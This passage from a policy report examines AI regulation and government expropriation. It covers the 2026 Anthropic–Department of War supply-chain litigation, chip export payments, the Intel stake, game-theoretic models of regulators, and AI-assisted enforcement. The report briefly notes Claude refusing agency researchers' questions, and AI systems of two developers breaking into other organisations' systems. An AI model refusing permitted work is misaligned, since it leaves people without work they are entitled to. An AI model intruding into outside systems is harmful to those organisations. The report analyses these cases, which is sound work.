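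The government's argument is strongest for operations already under way. A commander who plans around an AI system needs to know that it won't refuse an instruction and that its supplier won't object halfway through. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the government's evidence on two points: Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had described a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The Department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Department.

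The Department also denied wanting the two prohibited uses. According to the Maryland radio station WFMD, Department spokesperson Sean Parnell said in February that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the limits would have barely restricted the Department in practice, and the dispute was about who could set them. Anthropic didn't claim a right to the Department's business, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department switch suppliers.

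### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. It also found that Hegseth had misused § 3252 and had no reasonable basis for the designation.

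The court inferred the motive from officials' actions. A few days before they called Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security. Afterwards the Department kept negotiating a contract, saying "we are very close here". The government's justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Government lawyers also dropped the memorandum's main claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after the Department installed it. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had involved the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had helped fix them.

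In September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, whereas FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate one or add unwanted functions. The majority therefore did not require bad intent. It thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. It agreed that the Department had skipped required procedures but considered the error harmless. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, by Steptoe's account, she read FASCSA as requiring malicious intent too.

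The different wording explains how Anthropic could win one case and lose the other, but not why the courts disagreed about the government's motive. The California court saw retaliation for public criticism. The D.C. Circuit found, from the same basic facts, that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its advocacy. Disguised expropriation is hard to recognise, and here even judges who had the government's own record couldn't agree on why it acted.

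The rulings left one designation permanently blocked and the other in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

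### Bargaining, regulation and taking

The government took several different kinds of action toward Anthropic. Asking for "all lawful uses" was bargaining. The Department wanted the same term from every supplier, and even the California court said the Department was free to choose another supplier. If the Department had let the agreement lapse, Anthropic would have lost a customer but kept everything it owned.

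Keeping a risky product out of military systems is regulation if the government applies a known standard and shows how the product fails it. Congress wrote both statutes to keep such products out. The Department could have ended its dealings with Anthropic through ordinary purchasing procedures, but, as the law blog Notice & Comment observes, it used a rarely invoked statute instead.

The other measures come closer to taking. Using the Defense Production Act would have let the government control how Claude could be used, without Anthropic's consent. Hegseth didn't carry out that threat, but he did try to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated matters. Such a ban would strengthen the government's bargaining position. Suppose the government's own business is worth 100 to a developer and its contractors' unrelated business is worth 900. If the developer would lose only the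 government's business, it would refuse to give up anything it valued at more than 100, but if it would lose the contractors' business too, it would give up anything it valued at less than 1,000. The additional leverage comes from the government's power over other people's contracts, which it doesn't have as a customer.

Whether any of this was expropriation depends on the agreed rules. The California court held that no statute permitted the ban on unrelated business, so the ban fell outside those rules. The D.C. Circuit held that FASCSA permitted the narrower exclusion from the Department's own supply chain, so for now that exclusion is lawful, even if its purpose was to win a dispute over contract terms. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may turn a power meant for hostile suppliers into one used against American companies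 whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. Officials' threats of exclusion will also be more persuasive now that a court has upheld one.

The prospect of losing something it values restrains the Department. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and in August the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model. But Hegseth also told Anthropic that there were many other vendors, so he would lose less if it refused. The competitors who would gain Anthropic's contracts are like the merchants whom the ruler leaves alone while he takes from the builders.

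Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from four technology trade associations, and from employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. They may have feared similar treatment. Anthropic raised that concern itself in October, arguing that the ruling left American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Varona (2026) reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. But filing a brief requires little sacrifice, so this support doesn't show that a rival would turn down a contract on Anthropic's behalf.

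### Payments for export licences and shares in chipmakers

The government has also obtained money and shares from companies that make the chips AI runs on. In August 2025 the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to China. It had blocked the sales that spring by requiring licences. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent, and defended the sales by calling Nvidia's H20 chip obsolete. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15 per cent or more but had not published a regulation requiring it.

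The legal basis was weak, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application. The government could reply that the companies agreed to pay and that it had no duty to let them sell. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent. The next month he imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including those that pass through the United States on their way to buyers abroad. A tariff on imports rests on a trade statute, so the government no longer had to describe the payment as part of a bargain over a licence.

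A payment doesn't make a chip less useful to a foreign army. If the sales were dangerous, the payment resembled a bribe to ignore the danger. If they were harmless, the companies should have been allowed to make them without paying, and the payment was closer to a ransom. If the sales carried a modest risk, the payment could be defended as compensation to the public, like a pollution tax. That defence would be more convincing if the rate had come from an estimate of the risk instead of haggling between 15 and 20 per cent.

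The US government's purchase of shares in the chipmaker Intel looks more like a negotiated deal. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had won under the CHIPS Act of 2022 but not yet received, and the rest from a programme to make secure chips for the military. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that taxpayers should get shares in return for money that the previous administration had planned to give away.

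Intel also gained from the deal. The government dropped its right to reclaim some earlier grants or share in the profits from them, and it took no seat on the board. But it changed the terms of an award after making it, and paid less than the market price for the shares. Earlier that month, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign. Outsiders can't easily judge whether Intel agreed freely, because a company that expects to need export licences, tariff exemptions and military contracts has many reasons to agree.

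Like any stake in output, the shares give the government less reason to ruin Intel, but also less reason to penalise it when it deserves it. The government also gains when customers leave a competitor for Intel. If a government took a similar stake in a frontier AI developer while overseeing that developer's rivals, it would profit from being strict with the rivals and lenient with the developer it partly owned.

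### Whether weak enforcement or broad discretion is the greater danger

People who think enforcement is too weak can point to 2026, when two leading developers' systems broke into other organisations and, by early December, no public body had imposed a penalty under an AI law. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that some companies were under competitive pressure and might release products without enough testing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The fine calculation explains why a company under that pressure might take the risk.

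Some people want frontier AI developers to be supervised as banks are, by officials who can demand information at any time and use their own judgement about what to correct. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that no other form of regulation can keep the benefits of AI while avoiding its risks. It acknowledges that supervisors have real power and sometimes little accountability, and it accepts supervision only where nothing else would work and the aim matters more than the risk of giving officials discretion. It argues that frontier AI meets these conditions because the possible harm is immense.

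Koonin doubts that stronger powers would achieve much. Nuclear inspectors can look for reactors and enriched uranium, but he argues that a data centre training a dangerous model looks like one forecasting the weather. If so, the chance of detection, q, is low, and even large fines deter little. His argument is most convincing for secret or foreign projects. The leading American developers are well-known companies with customers and employees, and he accepts that domestic oversight can make them more transparent and accountable. The incidents of 2026 suggest a more ordinary problem, in that the regulator relied heavily on what the companies chose to disclose.

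Dickinson (2026), a critic of broad discretion, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for a particular technology invite biased enforcement and capture by large companies, and soon go out of date. He would rather leave most cases to general law, such as the rules on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm, which judges apply to everyone. General law already covers some harms from AI, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers. But courts usually act after someone has suffered a loss and can prove who caused it, so they are less useful for preventing a rare disaster, especially one whose damage exceeds everything the developer owns.

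The Anthropic dispute supports Dickinson's fear more than his remedy. Officials used wide discretion against a company that had disagreed with them, and one court called it retaliation. But they acted under military purchasing laws, when the federal government had no power to license AI models, so leaving AI-specific laws unwritten would not have protected Anthropic. A tighter definition of a supply chain risk might have. A rule requiring the government to hear the company first, and preventing it from excusing a failure to do so as harmless, might also have helped.

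Aldashev and Zanarone advised in 2014 working on whichever constraint binds, and that constraint differs between enforcers. The European AI Office and the American states look too weak to deter a profitable violation, at least until one of them imposes a serious penalty. The US executive branch has shown that it can interfere extensively in a company's business, but it lacks a credible promise not to. Raising the European fine ceiling from 3 to 6 per cent would not give the Department of War any more power over companies.

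If Congress gives the executive branch the power to approve models before release, officials could use that power for both enforcement and expropriation. A licensing official could stop a reckless developer before an accident happens, which a fine cannot do. But the official could also delay a cautious developer's model until the developer accepted a contract term or handed over some shares, and might never have to put the demand in writing. The degree of danger would depend on whether the official must decide by a deadline, publish the reasons for each refusal, and answer to a court that can see which other models were approved. People on both sides of the argument could settle these details in advance.

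## Formal models of AI regulation and what they assume about the regulator

Most formal models of AI regulation cannot represent an official who delays a safe AI system until its developer pays. In some, developers cannot break a safety rule, so the regulator has no decisions to make after writing one. In others, the regulator can save money by not enforcing the rule but cannot take anything from developers.

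### Rules that nobody can break

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example into a medical chatbot. The two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the general-purpose model, the finished product or both.

A low safety minimum that applies only to the finished product can make it less safe. Suppose, using numbers that are not Laufer and colleagues' own, that each company earns 2 for every unit of safety in the product, and that adding x units costs a company x². Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety of 2 and each company earns 3 after costs. Now suppose the regulator requires a safety of at least 1.6. The general-purpose developer can add nothing, because the specialist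 must then supply all 1.6 units to sell the product. The developer earns 3.2, the specialist earns about 0.6 after costs, and safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

Well-chosen minimums for both companies have the opposite effect. If the general-purpose model must reach 1.2 and the finished product 2.5, the developer earns about 3.6 and the specialist about 3.3. Both earn more than they would without regulation, and the product is safer, because each can rely on the other to meet its minimum.

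In Laufer and colleagues' equations, a minimum removes every lower level of safety from a company's options, so nobody has to detect a violation or pay to punish one. The result that a minimum can backfire also depends on this assumption. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that nobody enforces the minimum of 1.6, and the companies find out whether it is enforced only after the developer has invested. The developer can then expect to earn at most about 2.9 by cutting back, so it still adds 1 unit.

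*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates with the firms don't reflect the full benefits of its safety work. Minimum safety levels raise investment in this model, but strict ones reduce profits and may drive the provider out of the market.

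Laufer and colleagues reach a different result, which Tsoy attributes to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Tsoy also assumes that the minimum is enforced. In the model, the provider and the firms maximise profits, while the regulator has no costs or aims of its own. The model covers everyday failures, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks.

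In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), the regulator charges an entry fee that providers can recover only through a licence. If the fee is 10 and a non-compliant provider expects to recover 6, it chooses to stay out of the market. The paper examines how providers might exploit gaps in the regulator's requirements, which is the reverse of expropriation, where the regulator exploits providers.

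These simplifications are reasonable for deciding which companies a rule should cover. They can't show whether a regulator would enforce the rule.

### Users, developers and a regulator that may shirk

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models a regulator with its own costs and benefits. In the game, a user decides whether to adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to make it safe, and a regulator decides whether to enforce the safety rules. The regulator receives funding only if the user adopts the system.

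The table shows each player's payoff when the user adopts. The values come from Alalawi and colleagues' simulations in which the regulator gives up little to enforce, with the added assumption that the user loses 0.4 from an unsafe system. Making a system safe reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5. Enforcing reduces the regulator's payoff by 0.5, and punishing an unsafe developer reduces it by another 0.5.

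| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Doesn't enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Doesn't enforce | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

If the user doesn't adopt, nobody earns anything, but a safe developer and an enforcing regulator have each still spent 0.5.

Alalawi and colleagues model AI regulation using evolutionary game theory, in which the members of each group copy others who are doing better. In their model, a regulator does better by not enforcing, whatever the developer does. Regulators therefore learn to stop enforcing, and developers then learn to stop making safe systems. Harsher punishment for developers makes no difference, because no regulator would impose it. Users keep adopting AI systems if unsafe ones still do them some good, and stop if unsafe ones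 harm them.

Governments could reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. If the reward exceeds the cost of punishment by 1.5 and every user adopts, regulators do better by enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers, in turn, do better by making safe systems only while more than a third of regulators enforce. This can produce a cycle in which enforcement leads developers to make safe systems, regulators then find too few violators to justify enforcing and stop, and unsafe development returns.

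Alalawi and colleagues' other remedy is conditional trust. Users learn a regulator's reputation before deciding whether to use a system, and they avoid systems whose regulator doesn't enforce. Under conditional trust, a regulator that stops enforcing gets nothing instead of 3.5. If all users behave this way and all developers are safe, the regulator enforces when its funding, F, is greater than its cost of enforcing, E. This is an enforcement constraint, although the regulator loses its funding immediately instead of over many years.

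In the simulations with an enforcement cost of 0.5, conditional trust led to safe systems, active regulators and widespread adoption, even when unsafe systems were harmful. Conditional trust was not enough to produce these results when enforcement cost 5, more than the regulator's funding of 4. It could even reduce adoption of unsafe systems that would have done users some good.

Users don't need to know a regulator's record perfectly. If they notice a failure to enforce with probability s, the regulator enforces when sF is greater than E, where F is its funding and E is the cost of enforcement. With funding of 4, users must notice more than one failure in eight if enforcement costs 0.5, and more than three in four if it costs 3. *Trust or Check?* (2026) instead models trust as users checking a developer less often, and concludes that making checks easier encourages developers to be trustworthy.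 But checking a developer's product doesn't necessarily show whether its regulator is enforcing the rules.

### The same game played by language models

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the three-player game. In each run, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large took all three roles. Each player received a description of the payoffs and chose without communicating with the others. Games lasted either one round or ten.

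In the one-round games, conditional trust had opposite effects on the two language models. GPT-4o's players became more likely to adopt, make safe systems and enforce, even when enforcing cost more than the regulator's funding. Mistral Large's players tended to cooperate without conditional trust, even when enforcement was expensive, but with it they mostly stopped doing all three. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators began cooperatively but became less cooperative, while cooperation among Mistral Large's players fell at first and then recovered.

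Both language models faced the same payoffs, so the differences between them are better evidence about the models than about regulators. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the training data may have influenced the players, for example through text that expresses distrust of institutions. They also found that some differences shrank when they gave a player a personality, such as a strict regulator or a cautious user. The results are therefore weak evidence for or against conditional trust among people.

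### Paying regulators unless they miss something

A regulator rewarded for catching violators loses that reward when companies stop breaking the rules. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this problem for private regulators that governments license to oversee AI companies. In the model, companies race to introduce a new capability, and a company that skips precautions moves faster but risks a disaster. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection tools, and the companies see that decision before choosing how safe to be.

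In the main example, a regulator that spends 1 on good tools catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, and a regulator without them catches nobody. The government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company caught. Companies that notice which kind of regulator they face behave safely when it has good tools, so it earns no bounties and loses the 1 it spent. They behave unsafely under a regulator without good tools, which earns no bounties either but has spent nothing. Regulators therefore don't invest in the tools.

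Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every regulator 1.2 but takes the payment back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour it should have caught. A regulator with good tools deters the companies, keeps the payment and ends up with 0.2 after the cost of the tools. One without good tools loses the payment and ends up with nothing, so regulators now gain by investing. If regulators without good tools never catch anyone, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of the tools. If such a regulator could catch each of two unsafe companies half the time, it would catch both and keep the payment a quarter of the time, so the payment would have to exceed about 1.33.

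The incentive weakens if companies become safe whatever the regulator does. A regulator without tools then keeps the full 1.2, while one with tools keeps only 0.2. Some regulators stop investing, and unsafe behaviour can return. Larger payments keep more regulators vigilant, but they also slow companies down when society would benefit more from speed.

Vigilant incentives depend on the government discovering what a regulator missed, and Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need strong monitoring capacity to do this. They also compare private regulators with a government that oversees companies directly, and find that the government deters more unsafe behaviour but slows down more companies unnecessarily. The comparison assumes that private regulators may shirk to save money, while the government always invests in good tools.

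Because regulators lose the payment only for missing violations, they would have reason to raise false alarms if they could. A regulator without good tools could report every company as unsafe, never miss a violation, and collect 1.2 without spending anything. Regulators in the model don't have this option, but a real scheme would also need a penalty for false reports. Bova and colleagues warn that bounties might lead private regulators to fake or exaggerate findings, especially when companies are trying to be safe.

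### Licences and competition among private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes in detail the kind of system that Bova and colleagues modelled. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators able to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later.

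In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, frontier developers would have to pay a licensed company to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. A government expert group would judge whether the company's methods justified high confidence in the results. Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators could develop new tests faster than governments, because investors would fund them in the hope of winning business.

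A private regulator could lose its licence if it didn't achieve the outcomes the government set, which discourages shirking. Competition also limits expropriation, because developers could leave a regulator that charged too much. For example, if regulators usually charge 10 and switching costs a developer 3, a regulator that demanded more than 13 would lose the developer.

But developers may also switch to a more lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark want regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, with licences guaranteeing the quality of their work. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators that they think will evaluate them favourably. A government can measure leniency fairly easily when it leads to more car accidents, but much less easily when it makes a rare disaster more likely. A regulator that approves a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe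 each year has about a 99 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years.

A threat to revoke a private regulator's licence is believable only if other regulators can take over its work. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could limit each regulator's share of the market to keep several in business. That may be difficult for frontier AI, because there are only a few developers to divide among the regulators.

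Competition among private regulators doesn't stop the government that licenses them from abusing its power. Officials could threaten to revoke a regulator's licence unless it found fault with a developer they disliked. The developer could switch regulators, but the new one would need a licence from the same government. A regulator licensed in several countries, as Hadfield and Clark envisage, could resist such a threat more easily because it would lose only part of its business.

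### Whether any of these regulators can take from developers

Alalawi, Buscemi, Bova and their colleagues don't give their regulators the option to expropriate. Laufer and colleagues' regulator does nothing after announcing the minimums. Hadfield and Clark's policy proposal would let governments authorise private regulators to collect fines. This would give the regulators the means to take from developers, but Hadfield and Clark don't calculate when a regulator would be tempted to do so.

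Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, comes closer, with a regulator whose income comes from AI companies. The regulator arranges deals in which companies racing to build artificial general intelligence share data and computing capacity. It charges a fee for each deal, which a formula sets equal to the expected harm from the faster progress the deal makes possible, and spends the money on safety research.

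Companies take part voluntarily, which limits the fee, but perhaps not by much. Suppose a deal is worth 100 to two companies and arranging it themselves would cost 120. They would accept any fee below 100, so if the formula set the fee at 20, the regulator could charge almost 80 more without losing them. Kapelko derives a condition under which companies won't bypass the regulator, but relies on transparency and democratic governance to keep the regulator honest.

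### An extension of the three-player game with seizure

This report extends the game from Alalawi and colleagues by adding an option for the regulator to seize a share ψ of the developer's profit after users have adopted the system.

Suppose developers make safe systems, users adopt them, the regulator enforces, and the same parties meet every year. Let D be the developer's yearly profit. The regulator receives its funding F and spends E on enforcement, so it keeps F − E a year. If it seizes ψD, developers withdraw their systems from the next year onwards. Users then have nothing to adopt, and the regulator loses its funding for good but no longer has to spend E. At a discount rate of r, it gives up a future worth (F − E)/r. It therefore refrains from seizing when

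ψD ≤ (F − E)/r

This is the non-expropriation constraint for the three-player game. It can also be written as the lowest funding at which developers can trust the regulator:

F ≥ E + rψD

With conditional trust, the regulator needs funding only slightly above E to be willing to enforce. The non-expropriation constraint is stricter whenever there is something to seize, so a regulator willing to enforce may still be tempted to expropriate.

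Under the payoffs in Alalawi and colleagues' simulations with low enforcement costs, the regulator would have little reason to seize the developer's profit. That profit and the regulator's funding after costs are both 3.5 a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the regulator would lose future funding worth 35 by seizing at most 3.5. But this result depends on the regulator receiving as much funding as the developer receives from its customers, and a frontier developer could earn many times its regulator's budget.

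The next table compares a weak regulator with a strong one that enforces more cheaply and can take more of the developer's profit. The discount rate is 10 per cent.

| Regulator | Cost of enforcing, E | Share it can seize, ψ | Funding needed if profit is 3.5 | Funding needed if profit is 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 | 0.1 | 5.04 | 8.5 |
| Strong | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 21.5 |

If the developer's profit is 3.5, extra power makes the regulator easier to trust, because enforcement becomes much cheaper and there is little to seize. If the profit is 350, extra power makes the regulator harder to trust. A weak regulator with funding of 10 would leave the profit alone, since it could seize 35 but would lose 50. A strong regulator with the same funding would seize 210, since it would lose only 95. With these two regulators, Aldashev and Zanarone's trade-off appears once the developer's profit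 exceeds 90.

More funding would solve the problem if the amount depended on adoption, but the regulator would then be reluctant to act against an unsafe system that was popular, as it would be with any stake in output. A regulator funded from general taxation would lose nothing when developers withdrew, so solving the problem would require that it be unable to benefit from what it took from them. The European AI Office is closer to that position because it can't keep its fines.

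The extension assumes that developers will withdraw after a seizure. A developer with a profit of 350 would still keep 140 if the regulator took 60 per cent, so it might prefer to stay unless it could earn more elsewhere. A threat not to train the next model is more believable, because the developer won't train it if training costs 200 and it expects to keep only 140 of the earnings.

Developers may also mistake a seizure for a fine. At a profit of 350, the strong regulator would need funding of 26.75 instead of 21.5 if developers recognised only 80 per cent of seizures. The extension leaves out a government that wants control over a model rather than money, and competitors that would stay in the market to gain the victim's customers.

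The condition also assumes that a regulator calculates its future losses, whereas regulators in Alalawi and colleagues' model copy other regulators that are doing well. In the year it seized the profit, a strong regulator with funding of 25 would gain an extra 210 and look far more successful than one that didn't seize it. Other regulators might copy it before its loss of funding became visible, even if they would all do better in the long run by not seizing the profit.

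## When AI does the enforcing

Nearly all the enforcers so far have been people or organisations that people run. People need wages, overlook things and sometimes refuse orders. A government that gives some of their work to AI can see more and punish more cheaply, but it may also be able to take more. Eventually an AI system might hold the enforcer's power itself.

### A government that enforces with AI

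AI could affect every part of Aldashev and Zanarone's model. Software that reads every contract and payment, instead of a sample, raises the detection probability q. Software that prepares cases, issues penalties and freezes accounts lowers the punishment cost k. Such software, like better courts, may also show the ruler where people keep their money, which would raise the expropriable share ψ.

In the worked example, future cooperation is worth 5 to the ruler. When he hears of 80 per cent of breaches, cooperation is possible only if his power is between 0.5 and 0.625. If AI lets him hear of every breach, a smaller punishment deters the merchant, so the lower limit falls to 0.375 while the upper limit stays at 0.625.

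The same technology would probably also increase the ruler's power. At a power of 0.9, punishing a dishonest merchant costs him only 0.8, but seizing the builder's pay brings in 7.2. He would leave the pay alone only if the discount rate were at most about 0.28, instead of 0.4. If each period lasts four years, the limit falls from about 8.8 per cent a year to 6.3, so he would have to be more patient, but not extraordinarily patient.

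The danger is smaller if the government uses AI to send out fixed fines but doesn't give it access to every bank account. Suppose AI cuts the cost of punishment to 0.1 per unit of harm, while the ruler can still reach only half of anyone's income. Punishing then costs 0.8 and seizing brings in 4, both less than 5.

### A government that needs its citizens less

These calculations assume that the ruler loses all his income from the arrangement when people stop cooperating. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could change this. States have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in armies and police forces, and run courts and offices. That need gave even self-interested rulers a reason to educate people and extend political rights. If AI systems do most of this work and produce most of the taxable income, rulers lose much of that reason, even if every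 AI system does exactly what its owner wants.

Suppose the ruler could still earn 1 per period after cooperation ended, for example by taxing automated factories. He would then lose 1 per period from a breakdown instead of 2, so cooperation would be worth only 2.5 to him. Even if he heard of every breach, no level of power would make him both willing to punish and unwilling to seize. An outside income of only 0.4 per period would leave just one workable level of power.

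| Share of breaches the ruler hears of | Income he keeps if cooperation ends | Least power at which he punishes | Most power at which he doesn't seize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 100% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

AI might instead make people's cooperation more valuable. If it raised the value of the builder's work from 10 to 12, the surplus would double to 4 per period. Even with an outside income of 1, cooperation would be worth 7.5 to the ruler, and any power between about 0.06 and 0.94 would work. The outcome depends on how much of the new wealth would disappear if people stopped working with the ruler.

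Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that depends on AI revenue to a rentier state, which depends on oil or similar income and can use it to keep the army and the elite loyal. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the same comparison. They add that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for many public jobs and services. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and remained one. A government that doesn't need its citizens' money has one less reason to treat them well, though it can still do so.

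Irwin and colleagues want governments to introduce a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, before that reason disappears. At a rate of 10 per cent, an AI company would owe 10 cents on every dollar it billed. The tax could replace revenue that governments lose when people lose their jobs, but it would also give governments an income that doesn't depend on citizens' work. They would reduce this problem by taxing only services for final consumers, since the government would collect less if people could no longer afford them.

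Rulers also depend on people to carry out their orders. Myerson's captains could abandon a ruler who cheated one of them, and Dragu and Polborn's officials could stall. Kulveit and colleagues point out that automated police and soldiers would remove this check, and that AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew. A ruler who no longer fears overthrow has a longer horizon, which normally relaxes both constraints. But a longer horizon makes him treat people better only if he expects his future income to come from them.

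How soon this matters depends on how far AI replaces human work. Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60 per cent of US GDP still goes to labour, so a government that lost workers' cooperation today would lose a great deal of revenue.

### Early uses by agencies, and automated compliance

American agencies began using AI in enforcement some years ago. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a federal body that studies how agencies work, wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission used machine learning to identify suspicious filings and insider trading, and that the Environmental Protection Agency was experimenting with software that chose which facilities to inspect. A 2020 report counted 157 uses of AI across federal agencies, and a government survey two years later counted more than 1,200, including planned ones. Both counts covered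 all kinds of government work, so they don't show whether agencies caught more violators.

Software that chooses which factories to inspect can raise the probability of detecting violations without any new inspectors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 factories break a rule and an agency can inspect only 100 factories. Random visits would find about 10 violators. If 40 per cent of the factories the software selects are violators, the same number of visits would find 40. The agency would still need some random visits to learn about violators that the software overlooks.

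AI can also do much of the work of following the rules. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future AI systems to test models for dangers, watch for security incidents, write reports and answer regulators' questions. They generally disagree about how strictly governments should regulate AI, but both think cheaper compliance would make the choice less painful. Some burdens would remain, because an AI agent can't physically guard a data centre or shorten the wait if a rule makes developers hold a model's weights for six months before distributing them.

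Cheaper compliance also reduces the punishment needed to deter violations. In the earlier example, it took a fine of 20 to deter a firm from leaving out a safety measure that cost 10. If AI cut that cost to 2, a fine of 4 would be enough. Legislators could then lower the ceiling on fines, which would leave the regulator less able to take money from honest firms. But if a developer skips an evaluation to release its model a month early, cheaper compliance wouldn't reduce the necessary fine much, because releasing early would be as profitable as before.

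O'Keefe and Frazier propose that some rules take effect only when AI can automate compliance with them. Their sample law would fine anyone who exported, without permission, a model that made it much easier to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a tool could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with error rates of at most 1 per cent. They acknowledge that dangerous models might arrive before the tool does.

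Even a tool that met this standard would leave officials with a lot of discretion. If one model in 1,000 were dangerous, a tool with a 1 per cent error rate would flag about ten safe models for each dangerous one. Officials would have to decide which flagged models to investigate, and they could use that choice to pressure a developer they disliked.

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that a regulator's AI could advise companies without revealing to human officials what the companies disclosed. The regulator could then help more companies comply without its officials learning what those companies had worth taking. But O'Keefe and Frazier allow a possible exception for material that becomes relevant to a later dispute, and a regulator that wanted the material could start a dispute to get it.

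### What a later government could do with the system

A government with good intentions may build an enforcement system and then lose power to a government with worse intentions. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models this danger. An AI's judgments are uncertain, so a government that relies on them needs fixed criteria for deciding, from each judgment, whether to pass an action or flag it for review. Consistent criteria and good records help courts and auditors find violations, but they also let a later government submit a plan, see whether the system flags it, change the wording and try again.

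Peterson's example is a leader who wants to use a regulatory agency against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In an ordinary agency, the leader would have to persuade many officials to apply the rules selectively and give consistent justifications, and any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist. An AI system could handle many cases and write a plausible justification for each.

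This would make expropriation harder to recognise. In the Anthropic dispute, the California court held it against the government that its memorandum came late. With an AI system, officials could have prepared a convincing memorandum beforehand. In the worked example, if the ruler hears of every breach, no level of power works unless people recognise at least 60 per cent of his seizures.

Repeated attempts can make success likely even if each one usually fails. Suppose an attempt has a 1 per cent chance of passing review and doing lasting damage, and a government can make ten attempts at each of 20 offices. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Peterson summarises this kind of search with a simpler formula:

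chance of success = 1 − e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + η × scale × codification

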